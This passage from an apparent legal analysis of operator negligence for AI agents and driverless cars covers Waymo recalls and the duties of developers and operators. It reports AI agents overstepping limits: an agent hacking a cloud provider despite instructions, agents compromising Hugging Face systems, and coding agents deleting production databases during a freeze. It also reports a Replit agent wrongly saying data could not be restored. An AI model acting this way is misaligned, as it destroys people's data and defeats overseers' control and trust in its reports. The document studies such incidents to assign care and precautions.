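The second premise is the weakest. Abungu suggests decision trees and rule-based systems as alternatives, but accepts that they tend to be less accurate or harder to scale. Hand-written rules could not do the coding agent's job, so the choice is often between an agent that nobody fully understands and no agent. Abungu answers that developers who ignore known risks are still making a choice. That is fair, but an operator also chooses to use a system it doesn't understand, so the argument becomes broader than he intends.

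His article covers only claims against developers for personal injury, and only part of it carries over to operators. The dental software company did not design the model and cannot make it easier to understand, but it did choose the agent's passwords and the weekend it ran. Likewise, if the car's operator let its fleet use four-day-old maps, it could not fairly complain that nobody knew what a car would do at a closed ramp. His argument does not cover the clinics' lost income, because it is not a personal injury. The reform would not help the road workers much either, because the car's operator plainly owes them a duty already and the dispute would be about whether it took enough care.

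### Whether users can catch an AI's mistakes

While Abungu's article is about the people who build AI, *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) considers the people who use it, especially doctors and other professionals who receive its recommendations. A hospital might buy a tool for recommending treatments because it finds patterns that no doctor can see. When a recommendation is wrong, the doctor often has no sound basis for rejecting it, so being more careful with that patient would make no difference. A court can then assess only the decision to use the tool. If that decision was reasonable, Selbst argues, the court must either hold the doctor liable for an error that nobody could have caught, which is strict liability, or leave the patient without compensation.

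Explainable tools help with only some errors. Selbst describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients did die less often, probably because they sought help early and received emergency treatment. Doctors could see that the rating made no medical sense as a guide to who needed care, because both illnesses affect breathing. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, they could not have judged whether the link made sense.

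Herbosch thinks the existing law needs only refinement. Anyone who relies on an AI system can foresee that it will sometimes be wrong, and usually what kind of harm will follow. Relying on it therefore means taking a risk, and courts have long known how to judge risk-taking. A doctor whose patient dies is negligent only if the doctor took an unreasonable risk. Likewise, a court can examine whether the operator chose a suitable agent, supervised it properly, and was right to keep relying on it.

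In an unstable setting, reasonable care depends largely on whether the operator was right to keep relying on the agent. On Herbosch's view, even if the software company made a sensible decision in March to adopt the coding agent, it may still have been wrong to let the agent run on the Saturday of the move. This seems right, because the company knew that the conditions behind its March decision no longer held. Selbst's problem remains where an error is undetectable and the operator has no reason to think anything has changed.

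Most mistakes in unstable settings are also easier to recognise than a wrong treatment. Selbst distinguishes tools that go beyond human abilities from tools that copy them, such as a driverless car's vision system. Any driver can see that cones mark a closed ramp, and any engineer who opened the bookings table could see next month's appointments. But nobody may be looking, because people are bad at watching a machine that seldom requires intervention. Selbst notes that some carmakers planned to skip the kind of automation in which a driver has to take over at short notice. Courts could demand extraordinary attention from the person watching, or they could accept that an ordinary person's attention wanders and leave more victims uncompensated.

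Herbosch would slightly relax the standard of care for people who oversee routine, repetitive work. This is easier to accept for the engineer monitoring the agent than for the company, which can give the agent fewer permissions or have it stop at risky steps. He also argues that the more an operator knows about an agent's limits, the more care it owes. On its own, that rule would give companies a reason not to read the developer's warnings. A duty to find out about the limits removes most of that incentive, because the company is then responsible for what it would have learned from the warnings.

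### Foreseeing the unforeseen

Some members of the IMDA group went further and suggested that anyone who uses an agent has accepted the risk of surprises. But unless someone defines the type of harm, an operator would be liable for anything its agent did, however careful the operator had been, and negligence would in effect become strict liability.

One way to limit what an operator must foresee is to look at the agent's access. An agent that can delete tables can destroy records, and an agent with a company credit card can waste money, but neither can run over a road worker. Before starting an agent, an operator could list the kinds of harm that its permissions make possible, and a court could treat every harm that should have been on the list as foreseeable. This works less well for an agent with a web browser, because it can reach almost any system on the internet.

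For such agents, whether an operator could have foreseen the kind of harm may depend on the date. In 2020 Selbst could still treat it as unrealistic that a program would surprise people by acting outside its task. AlphaGo, a program that beat a champion at the board game Go, had made a move so strange that one expert took it for a mistake, but it was still playing Go. Phoning in a bomb threat to avoid losing would have been a different kind of surprise. Selbst expected the kinds of harm to become harder to foresee only if AI became more autonomous and could do many different things.

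In May 2026 the IMDA paper still called it arguable that a personal assistant's decision to hack was an abnormal escalation. By November, OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright. OpenAI attributed this to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and said it had notified dozens of third parties about its agents' activity. The main model involved was an internal research model, so the incident doesn't show how often ordinary products do this. But an operator that now gives a general-purpose agent a browser and a difficult task will struggle to argue that a break-in was an unforeseeable kind of harm.

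### The Singapore hypothetical

Once a danger is foreseeable, a court has to decide who should have done something about it. The IMDA group worked through this question using its example of the assistant agent that breaks into a cloud provider's servers to book a class. Company Y supplies the agent. Its terms forbid illegal use, warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and make users responsible for what it does. The user, Alice, limits how much the agent can spend. Whenever she gives it a new task, she repeats her instruction to check with her first. The cloud provider has taken the usual security measures, and its service agreement mentions maintenance. The break-in causes further downtime, and some people whose documents leak become victims of identity theft.

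The group started from what each party controlled, and worked out what reasonable care might then have required.

| Party | What it controls | Measures the group considered |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, built-in limits | Train the model to follow instructions, guard against illegal and harmful acts, and disclose where these safeguards fall short |
| Tool provider, whose software operates the browser | The tool, its security and access limits | Possibly block sites known to be harmful. The tool itself worked as intended |
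| Company Y | The agent's design, tools and approval features | Test whether the agent follows instructions and avoids unsafe acts, fix poor results, give users a way to oversee it, and disclose the remaining risks |
| Alice | Instructions, approvals, monitoring | Tell the agent to ask before high-impact actions, and monitor it as far as a reasonable non-technical user would |
| Cloud provider | Its own servers | Standard security, and possibly measures aimed at agents |
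| People whose data leaked | Where they keep their documents | None |

The table has no row for a business that deploys an agent, because Alice uses hers privately, but the paper's annex covers such businesses. They control which data the agent can reach, whether it can read, write or delete, what extra safeguards apply, and how people oversee it. The dental software company controlled all of these. Likely mistakes by such businesses include using an agent for the wrong task and failing to periodically test or monitor it.

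The group accepted that everyone in the example might have taken reasonable care and the break-in could still have happened. Alice's instruction was clear, and according to the agent's written reasoning, it classed the break-in as high-impact but went ahead anyway. The paper warns that such reasoning does not always accurately record why a model acted. If it was accurate here, a better-worded instruction would probably have made no difference. Alice also could not reasonably have stayed up all night to watch the agent.

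Company Y is in a weaker position than the group's conclusion suggests. Online services often go down for maintenance, so the company could have tested what its agent does when a service it needs is unavailable. It could also have limited the agent's access so that its only option was to stop. Such a limit can protect people even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions.

### Several companies on one site

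Building sites have a similar problem because several contractors may control different parts of the same hazard. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, addressed this in a 1999 directive on sites with several employers. When a hazard is a violation of its rules, OSHA inspectors classify each employer by its relation to the hazard.

- A *creating* employer caused the hazard. OSHA can cite it even if only another company's workers are in danger.
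- An *exposing* employer has its own workers near the hazard. If it knew of the danger, or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence, it must do what its authority allows. If it cannot fix the hazard, it must ask someone who can, warn its workers and protect them in some other way. In extreme cases it must take them off the job.
- A *correcting* employer has the job of fixing such hazards, for example by maintaining guardrails.
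- A *controlling* employer, usually the general contractor, supervises the site and can make others correct hazards. It must take reasonable care to prevent and detect violations, but doesn't have to inspect as often as it would to protect its own workers.

One company can have several of these roles, and OSHA can cite more than one company for the same hazard. In the database case, a contractor that moves the bookings table without telling anyone creates the hazard. A firm hired to maintain the backups would have the correcting role. The software company has the controlling role because it can pause both the move and the agent. A clinic that hears about the trouble on Saturday is like an exposing employer. It cannot repair the database, but it can complain to the supplier and print Monday's appointments.

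The directive is especially useful for changing settings because it links how often a controlling employer should inspect to how quickly hazards change as work progresses. OSHA also considers what the employer knows about each contractor's safety record. In one of the directive's examples, a carpentry firm maintains the guardrails on a 15-storey project. The firm checks every floor twice a day and repairs damage as soon as it finds or hears of it. Workers damage a rail after the afternoon check, nobody reports it, and an OSHA inspector finds it early the next morning. OSHA would not cite the firm, because its system of checks was reasonable.

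The directive covers government penalties rather than claims for damages, and it protects workers but not the public. It also depends on detailed safety rules, and no equivalent rules exist for a database move. Still, it adds to the IMDA table, which assigns duties by each party's place in the supply chain. On a changing site, a company that was only near a hazard in the morning may have created a new one by the afternoon, and its duties should change accordingly.

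### Blaming the agent

An operator sued in California cannot defend itself by arguing that its AI agent caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from AB 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and it applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law's definition of AI includes systems that affect physical or virtual environments, so it covers both the car and the coding agent (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

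Under AB 316, a claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong, so operators are not liable for everything their agents do. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The software company could not argue that it isn't responsible because the agent deleted the table on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to delete a table to clear a backup error. Both arguments rely on the agent's unpredictability, and judges will have to decide when an argument about foreseeability is just the barred autonomy defense reworded.

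The statute may change less than it seems to, because the defence was already weak. Dickinson Wright points to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information from its website chatbot, although the airline had argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a US Senate bill announced in October 2026 and still a proposal, would go further and expose both developers and operators to civil and criminal liability when their agents hack.

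### Contracts that pass responsibility on

Developers can also try to pass responsibility to operators by contract. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A clause like this can decide which company ultimately pays, but it ordinarily binds only the companies that agreed to it.

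Suppose a patient's infection spreads after a lost appointment, and the patient wins $200,000 from the dental software company. Suppose also that a fault in the AI firm's model was partly to blame. The clause may prevent the software company from recovering any of that money from the AI firm. But the patient never signed the clause, so it does not bind them, and they can still sue the AI firm directly. For the same reason, the software company cannot escape the patient's claim by showing that its own terms make the clinics responsible.

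The law also limits what the parties can agree to. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, which comes from an English statute of 1977, stops businesses from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by their negligence. They can exclude liability for other losses from negligence only if the term is reasonable. The IMDA group worried that without such limits every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility and leave the risk with the end user. It also noted that a disclaimer may affect whether a company owed a duty of care.

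A developer's warning can also count against the operator, because it is evidence of what the operator knew. If the AI firm had warned that its agent sometimes deletes files it takes to be unused, the software company could hardly call the loss of the bookings unforeseeable. A general warning that agents may act unexpectedly gives an operator little idea of what to guard against, and the IMDA group recognised that developers of general-purpose agents find it hard to be more specific.

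Contracts can also make mistakes easier to undo. The IMDA paper gives the example of a company whose agent buys goods all week while staff check the purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week, so that staff can still reverse a bad order when they find it.

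## Physical settings that change: road works, floods and building sites

In April 2026, six driverless Waymo taxis in Phoenix, Arizona, drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones, much as the car in the invented motorway case might have. A month later, seven more entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet (Google's parent company), builds the driving system, owns the cars and runs the taxi service, so it is both developer and operator.

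Waymo had to report these events to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, because it decided to recall the driving system. Waymo can repair its own cars by sending them new software, without the garage visit that a recall usually requires. Its reports give only the company's side, but they are unusually useful because they date both the events and the company's responses.

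### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

The dates below come from the version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that Waymo submitted on 2 July.

| Date in 2026 | Events | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passes a ramp closure sign in Phoenix and enters a construction zone | |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same | |
| 20 April | | A safety committee begins a series of meetings and restricts freeway driving |
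| 18 May | Seven cars enter freeway lanes under construction in the Bay Area | |
| 19 May | | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | | A more senior safety board decides to recall 3,871 driving systems |
| 16 June | | Waymo starts sending out new software |
| 25 June | | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| 29 June | | Every driverless car has the new software |

The first restriction covered only Phoenix, according to *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* (2026), while the second took Waymo's cars off every freeway. The company had been selling freeway rides in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Miami.

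In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise closure signs for work that the road authority had planned in advance. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that separated a closed lane from the open one beside it. Waymo said that in May the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a car that drove through a construction zone that month, described signs, lights and police in the distance. He said that the car sped up and that he told his fiancée they were going to die (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

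### After the first, the sixth and the thirteenth

After 11 April, Waymo had evidence that one of its cars could miss a closure sign. The strength of that evidence depends on how many closed ramps its cars had handled correctly. In an invented example, suppose the company is 95 per cent sure that its cars enter only 1 closed ramp in 10,000, and gives a 5 per cent chance to a fault that makes them enter 1 in 100. One entry in 20 encounters with closed ramps would raise the probability of the fault to about 81 per cent, but one entry in 1,000 encounters would lower it to below 0.1 per cent, because the fault would have produced about ten entries.

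Reasonable care after the first event therefore probably meant finding out how often the cars met closed ramps and what they did there, and taking easy precautions in the meantime. The road authority had planned the closures, so Waymo could have compared its maps with the published list and kept its cars off those ramps. It would be much harder to argue that one event required the company to stop using freeways across the country.

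The committee's first recorded meeting took place nine days after the 11 April event and one day after five more. It is unclear when anyone at Waymo first noticed the 11 April event. But the company owned the car and its recordings, so a court could find that reasonable inquiry would have uncovered the event within those nine days.

Five entries on 19 April made a rare slip a very unlikely explanation. In the example above, they would make the fault almost certain even if the fleet had met hundreds of closures that day. Waymo's cars run the same software and can be expected to repeat an error, whereas human drivers who miss the same sign do so independently. But a fleet operator can warn every other car about a closure as soon as one car gets it wrong, an advantage human drivers lack. If two of the five entries were into the same zone, Waymo could have prevented the second with information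 its own car had already collected.

Restricting driving in Phoenix was probably not enough. The cars there had passed physical signs without recognising them, American road-work signs look much the same in every state, and Waymo's cars elsewhere ran the same software. Waymo could argue that the fault looked local. If the Phoenix cars had gone in only because closures were missing from their maps, better closure information for Phoenix would have solved the problem, and the company would have had no reason to expect cars elsewhere to drive between cones. But missing closures would not explain the missed signs. After *Hughes*, the case of the boys and the paraffin lamp, it wouldn't help Waymo much that the Bay Area cars entered by a different route, because the company had already seen the same kind of danger six times.

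Waymo also had options between a limit in one city and a halt in all of them, such as keeping its cars in every city off stretches of freeway with scheduled work. Suppose this would have cost $4,000 a night outside Phoenix, and that each entry into a work zone carries a 1 in 500 chance of a death, which the company values at $10 million. Each entry then has an expected cost of $20,000, so the precaution pays for itself if it prevents one entry every five nights. Phoenix had just had six entries in nine days. On these invented figures, reasonable care required the precaution if the other cities together had at least about a third of Phoenix's risk.

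The limit in Phoenix was a sensible first step on 20 April, when the committee had barely started its review. It was much less convincing four weeks later, unless the company had found a cause specific to Phoenix. By 19 May Waymo had seen thirteen entries in two regions, by two different routes, and didn't yet know why. It stopped freeway driving everywhere, the only precaution that would work whatever the cause.

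### The repair and the November ban

The new software improved the cars' recognition of freeway construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and slowed a car down when it detected that it might be in one. It also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in those zones. Outside the car, Waymo made changes to identify planned closures better and to let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. This mixture is sensible because the other measures could still work if a car failed to recognise the cones.

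Waymo restarted public freeway rides in Phoenix on 29 July. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The eight presumably include three cars that entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. On 6 November, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

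On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, using a power, gained only in April, to impose targeted restrictions. A department spokesperson, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed out that the new incidents followed the restrictions and repairs made after May. Waymo then stopped freeway service in other states too. It filed another recall, 26E086, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. By the end of November it still had no permanent repair.

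It is hard to tell how much the June software helped. Waymo's report lists 13 entries into closed lanes during the roughly six months it sold freeway rides before the first nationwide pause. It had 11 more in the four and a half months after cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. How these counts compare depends on how many miles the cars drove in each period. By the rule of thumb for clean runs, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with closed lanes and no entries to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000. It can collect some of that evidence safely because it has continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

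Waymo's conduct in the autumn looks worse than its conduct in April. In April it had one unexplained event and then five more within days. By 1 October it had a history of 13 entries and had made a repair meant to prevent them, so the next entry was immediate evidence that the repair was incomplete. Waymo could reasonably have kept some cars on freeways while it investigated, but it would have needed a good reason for letting them encounter more closures. The nationwide pause came after 11 events and an order from a regulator.

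### A car that saw the water

On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The flood swept the car into a creek (TTNews, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*).

Waymo's first response was much faster here. In the flood report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company said it imposed extra restrictions the same day through weather controls and map changes. These excluded conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, and Waymo applied them to all 3,791 affected systems. It also paused service in San Antonio. Four days later its safety board decided on a recall, although the company had no permanent repair.

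The temporary limits did not prevent a similar event. On 20 May, during storms in Atlanta, another unoccupied Waymo drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. CarScoops reported that it was stuck for about an hour. By the next day, Waymo had also halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston.

A weather limit protects a car only if someone predicts the flood. Waymo says it uses National Weather Service alerts to prepare its vehicles, but a blocked drain can flood an underpass without any alert. In those floods the car has to act on what its own sensors detect. Stopping abruptly on a 40 mph road in heavy rain is also dangerous, which may be one reason a permanent repair takes time. But after 20 April Waymo could not argue that the information had been unavailable, because the San Antonio car's sensors had detected the flood and the car continued anyway.

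The same-day restrictions were a reasonable response to a first event with nobody on board, but they obviously didn't cover floods that nobody forecasts. Until the cars could reliably stop for deep water, Waymo could have covered those floods too by suspending service whenever heavy rain was likely, as it did in Atlanta and three Texas cities after the second event. It would have lost a lot of service time in a wet spring, and some passengers would have travelled instead with human drivers, who also sometimes drive into floods.

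### School buses

A third recall involved a change that Waymo made itself. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do, and by mid-September most of its driverless cars were running it. Some of them stopped for a school bus but then drove on to get out of the way, because the software wrongly classed them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The rule about not blocking buses was older and had caused no such trouble until a change elsewhere in the software triggered it wrongly.

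Waymo's report to the regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), dates the first known event to 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports. Waymo's committee approved an urgent software repair on 30 October, and all 3,067 affected systems had it by 17 November. The company filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

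Cars continued to pass stopped school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up pupils, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, but they would hardly be the benchmark under a test such as Britain's "careful and competent" driver.

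The November software repair could not have prevented the assistant's mistake. If the car had stayed put whenever its sensor data conflicted with the assistant's answer, the wrong answer would have caused only a short wait.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said every car had been repaired. Waymo responded that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The NTSB's school-bus investigation remained open in late November, as did separate inquiries by both agencies into a Waymo that struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January.

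### Waymo's side of the case

None of these recalls is a finding of negligence. A recall means that a company or regulator has identified a safety defect, which can happen even when the company has taken all reasonable care. An open inquiry is even weaker evidence of negligence. No court has ruled on whether Waymo was negligent in these events, and most of them caused no injury for which anyone could claim damages.

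In its favor, Waymo also imposed restrictions before any regulator ordered them. It stopped freeway driving in Phoenix the day after the sixth entry and on all freeways the day after the thirteenth, and it limited driving near possible floods on the day of the San Antonio event. NHTSA's letters acknowledging the recalls show that Waymo reported the flood defect a week after deciding on a recall and the construction-zone defect after four days, both within the five working days that federal rules allow. A legal rule that treated every such step as an admission of guilt would encourage operators to delay taking them.

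Waymo's general safety record is strong. In September 2026 the company said that its cars were involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found from federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents in Los Angeles had still tripled the previous year as the company put more cars on the road. Total crashes can rise while the rate falls if the fleet drives many more miles.

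This record matters when a court weighs the harm a restriction might cause. If Waymo's figure also held for a particular trip, a passenger who switched to an ordinary taxi would face 20 times the risk of a serious crash. Reasonable care would then sometimes favour keeping the service open. But pausing freeway trips need not send passengers to another company, because Waymo can take slower routes on ordinary streets.

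The average also includes very few closed freeway lanes, so it has the same weakness as the invented fleet's 100,000 safe exits. The risk to road workers depends on how often a Waymo enters their lane and how fast it is going, and neither the 95 per cent figure nor the falling crash rate measures that.

If a Waymo now injured a road worker, the earlier recalls would be important evidence of what the company knew. American evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them. The rules don't protect repairs and recalls made before the injury, so the worker's lawyers could show a jury the dates of all 24 listed entries and ask what Waymo did after each one.

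### Mines and building sites

Mining companies have run driverless haul trucks since 2008, on sites where the roads move as digging advances. They manage the danger largely by keeping people away from the trucks, which drive themselves only inside a marked zone with controlled entry. A staffed vehicle normally needs equipment that transmits its position before it can enter, and people on foot stay out of any part of the zone that controllers haven't closed to trucks. When a road moves, staff have to update the trucks' map and redraw the zone around the road.

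In August 2014 a driverless haul truck and a manned water cart collided at a mine in Western Australia. The truck had turned across the cart's path at a junction, and the cart's driver suffered minor injuries. The state's mines regulator criticised how the mine managed changes to the roads in its control system. The driver also did not know which route the truck was about to take. Both vehicles had permission to be in the zone, so controlled entry could not protect the driver. Protecting the driver required an accurate map and a way for the driver to see what the truck would do next.

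Keeping people and machines apart can prevent injuries even when the machines fail. After heavy rain in February 2019, two driverless trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in the same state, and nobody was hurt because neither truck had anyone in it.

Building sites are harder to divide into zones, because electricians, scaffolders and delivery drivers share the same ground, and a route that was clear in the morning may have a trench across it by the afternoon. American rules require a competent person to inspect trenches every day and after rain. The operator of an autonomous excavator could have someone check and redraw its working zone at the same times, and again whenever another crew moves in. Where the site is too crowded for a separate zone, the operator could run the machine after the other crews leave.

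On a freeway, workers occupy the closed zone and autonomous vehicles must stay out, the reverse of the arrangement at a mine. Mine controllers can stop their trucks before anyone moves a road, but a highway crew setting out cones has no such control over passing robotaxis. When the Waymo tried to get past the traffic break on Interstate 280, several officers had to block it with their patrol cars. The highway patrol said it had had no communication with the company about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

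## Digital settings that change: migrations, code freezes and test systems

Software companies protect customers much as mines protect drivers, by keeping risky work in a separate zone. Customers depend on the *production* system, which holds the real bookings and payments. Engineers try out changes on *staging*, a copy that can break without affecting customers. A company may also declare a *code freeze*, a period when nobody may change the production system. The boundary between the zones is least clear during a *migration*, when a company moves data or programs from one system to another and the new copy gradually becomes the one customers use.

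An agent working in staging can still reach production if it has the right *credentials* (the passwords, keys and tokens that a system accepts as proof of permission). Labeling a system "staging" or "frozen" describes what the engineers intend, but it doesn't restrict an agent whose credentials work everywhere.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software lets car rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the accident in four steps.

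1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it had were not the ones the system expected.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk on Railway's servers. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do this it needed a credential, and it found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token so that PocketOS could add and remove web addresses for its services.
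4. It used the token to send Railway a single delete command, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and the backups stored with it disappeared too. The deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. The newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. Crane restored it and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the missing data. The recovery took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive were in touch, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

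The table sets out ordinary precautions that could have broken this chain. The costs are rough estimates.

| What happened | Missing precaution | Who controlled it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent met a login error and kept going | A setting that stops the agent until someone approves its next step | PocketOS and Cursor | A few minutes of an engineer's time |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | Keeping credentials out of files the agent can read | PocketOS | An hour or two, once |
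| The token could delete volumes | A token limited to managing web addresses | Railway designed the options and PocketOS chose one | Minutes for PocketOS, development work for Railway |
| The agent chose a volume that production used | A check of which systems use the volume | PocketOS and Cursor, through the agent's setup | Seconds |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | A delay during which the customer can undo the command | Railway | Two days of storage |
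| The backups disappeared too | A recent copy stored somewhere else | PocketOS | A monthly storage bill |
| Recovery took until Sunday | Emergency staff who can find and restore the offsite copies | Railway | Weekend shifts |

PocketOS's precaution against the first failure was a set of written rules, which Crane says told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When he questioned the agent afterwards, it generated an explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which is plausible, although such explanations can be wrong. Crane concludes that written rules are only advisory, and that tokens and the systems that carry out commands have to enforce the limits. He is right, but this weakens his other argument, that PocketOS had done what vendors recommend by buying a top model and giving it explicit safety rules. A better model may make fewer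 mistakes, but with the same token it can do just as much damage when it makes one.

PocketOS and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted, so every token could do anything. Railway's engineer Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, such as staging. PocketOS's token covered the company's whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made the broadest option the easiest to pick.

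Railway's narrower tokens might not have helped much. A token for managing the web addresses of live services presumably needs access to production. Abdelwahab's list for ordinary tokens includes limits on where a token works but none on what it can do there, so a token confined to production might still have been able to delete the production volume. Keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it would have protected PocketOS better.

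Railway is in a weak position on the deletion itself. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but commands sent by programs took effect at once, and automated scripts had long relied on that. Within days of the accident Railway extended the delay to those commands, which suggests that the change was fairly easy to make. A claimant might not be able to use that change as evidence, but could point to the website's delay, which existed before the accident. Railway also knew that agents would be sending it commands, since Crane notes that it had promoted a connection for AI tools the day before the accident.

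PocketOS is hardest to defend on backups. Railway documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups. A company whose customers cannot run their businesses without its database should read the documentation and keep another copy elsewhere. This was ordinary practice long before coding agents, because engineers can delete volumes by mistake too. Railway did keep separate disaster backups offsite, but PocketOS could not count on them because it didn't know whether it could recover them.

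Each company can truthfully say that the other could have prevented the loss. That may affect how a court divides the damages, but it doesn't excuse either for skipping an easy precaution of its own. Like the dental clinics, the rental firms would probably have to rely on their contracts. Crane said that PocketOS had contacted lawyers.

### A freeze that nothing enforced

PocketOS could have learned from a similar accident nine months earlier. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. In July 2025, during a code freeze, the agent deleted the production database. It held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to the report reproduced in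 AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

Neither of the usual protections was in place. Replit used one database for both development and production, although SaaStr had assumed they were separate. The code freeze was only an instruction to the agent. SaaStr says that it gave eleven warnings in capital letters and that Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze.

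Most of the missing precautions were therefore under Replit's control. It sold the tool to people who weren't programmers, and a reasonable non-programmer wouldn't think to ask whether two databases were really one. But if most of the eleven warnings came before the deletion, SaaStr already knew that the agent didn't reliably obey them. At that point, reasonable care meant closing the agent until the freeze ended, or at least saving a copy of the data where the agent couldn't reach it.

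The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he restored it anyway. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, includes database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's answer. An operator's duty to make reasonable inquiries continues after an accident, so the operator should check the documentation or ask the supplier before giving up on lost data.

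Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its restore function and announced a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. Separating the databases is the most useful of these changes because it is a durable precaution. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. A platform could enforce one by withdrawing the agent's permission to write to production until a person restores it. This would disrupt very little work because nobody is supposed to change production during a freeze.

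After the Replit incident, an operator could hardly argue that nobody knew an agent might ignore a written ban on destructive commands. Crane also lists earlier complaints about Cursor, the tool PocketOS used, including one from December 2025 in which a user told the agent not to run anything and it kept running commands. He may have found these complaints only after his own accident, but they were public, and a search before giving the agent access to PocketOS's files would have taken a few minutes.

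### Amazon's "user error"

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an incident with Kiro, a coding agent it develops and uses. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro change a system used by customers, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption (Reuters' summary, in The Standard). Employees told the Financial Times that AWS's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed the usual approval from a second person (Futurism's *Internal Saboteur*).

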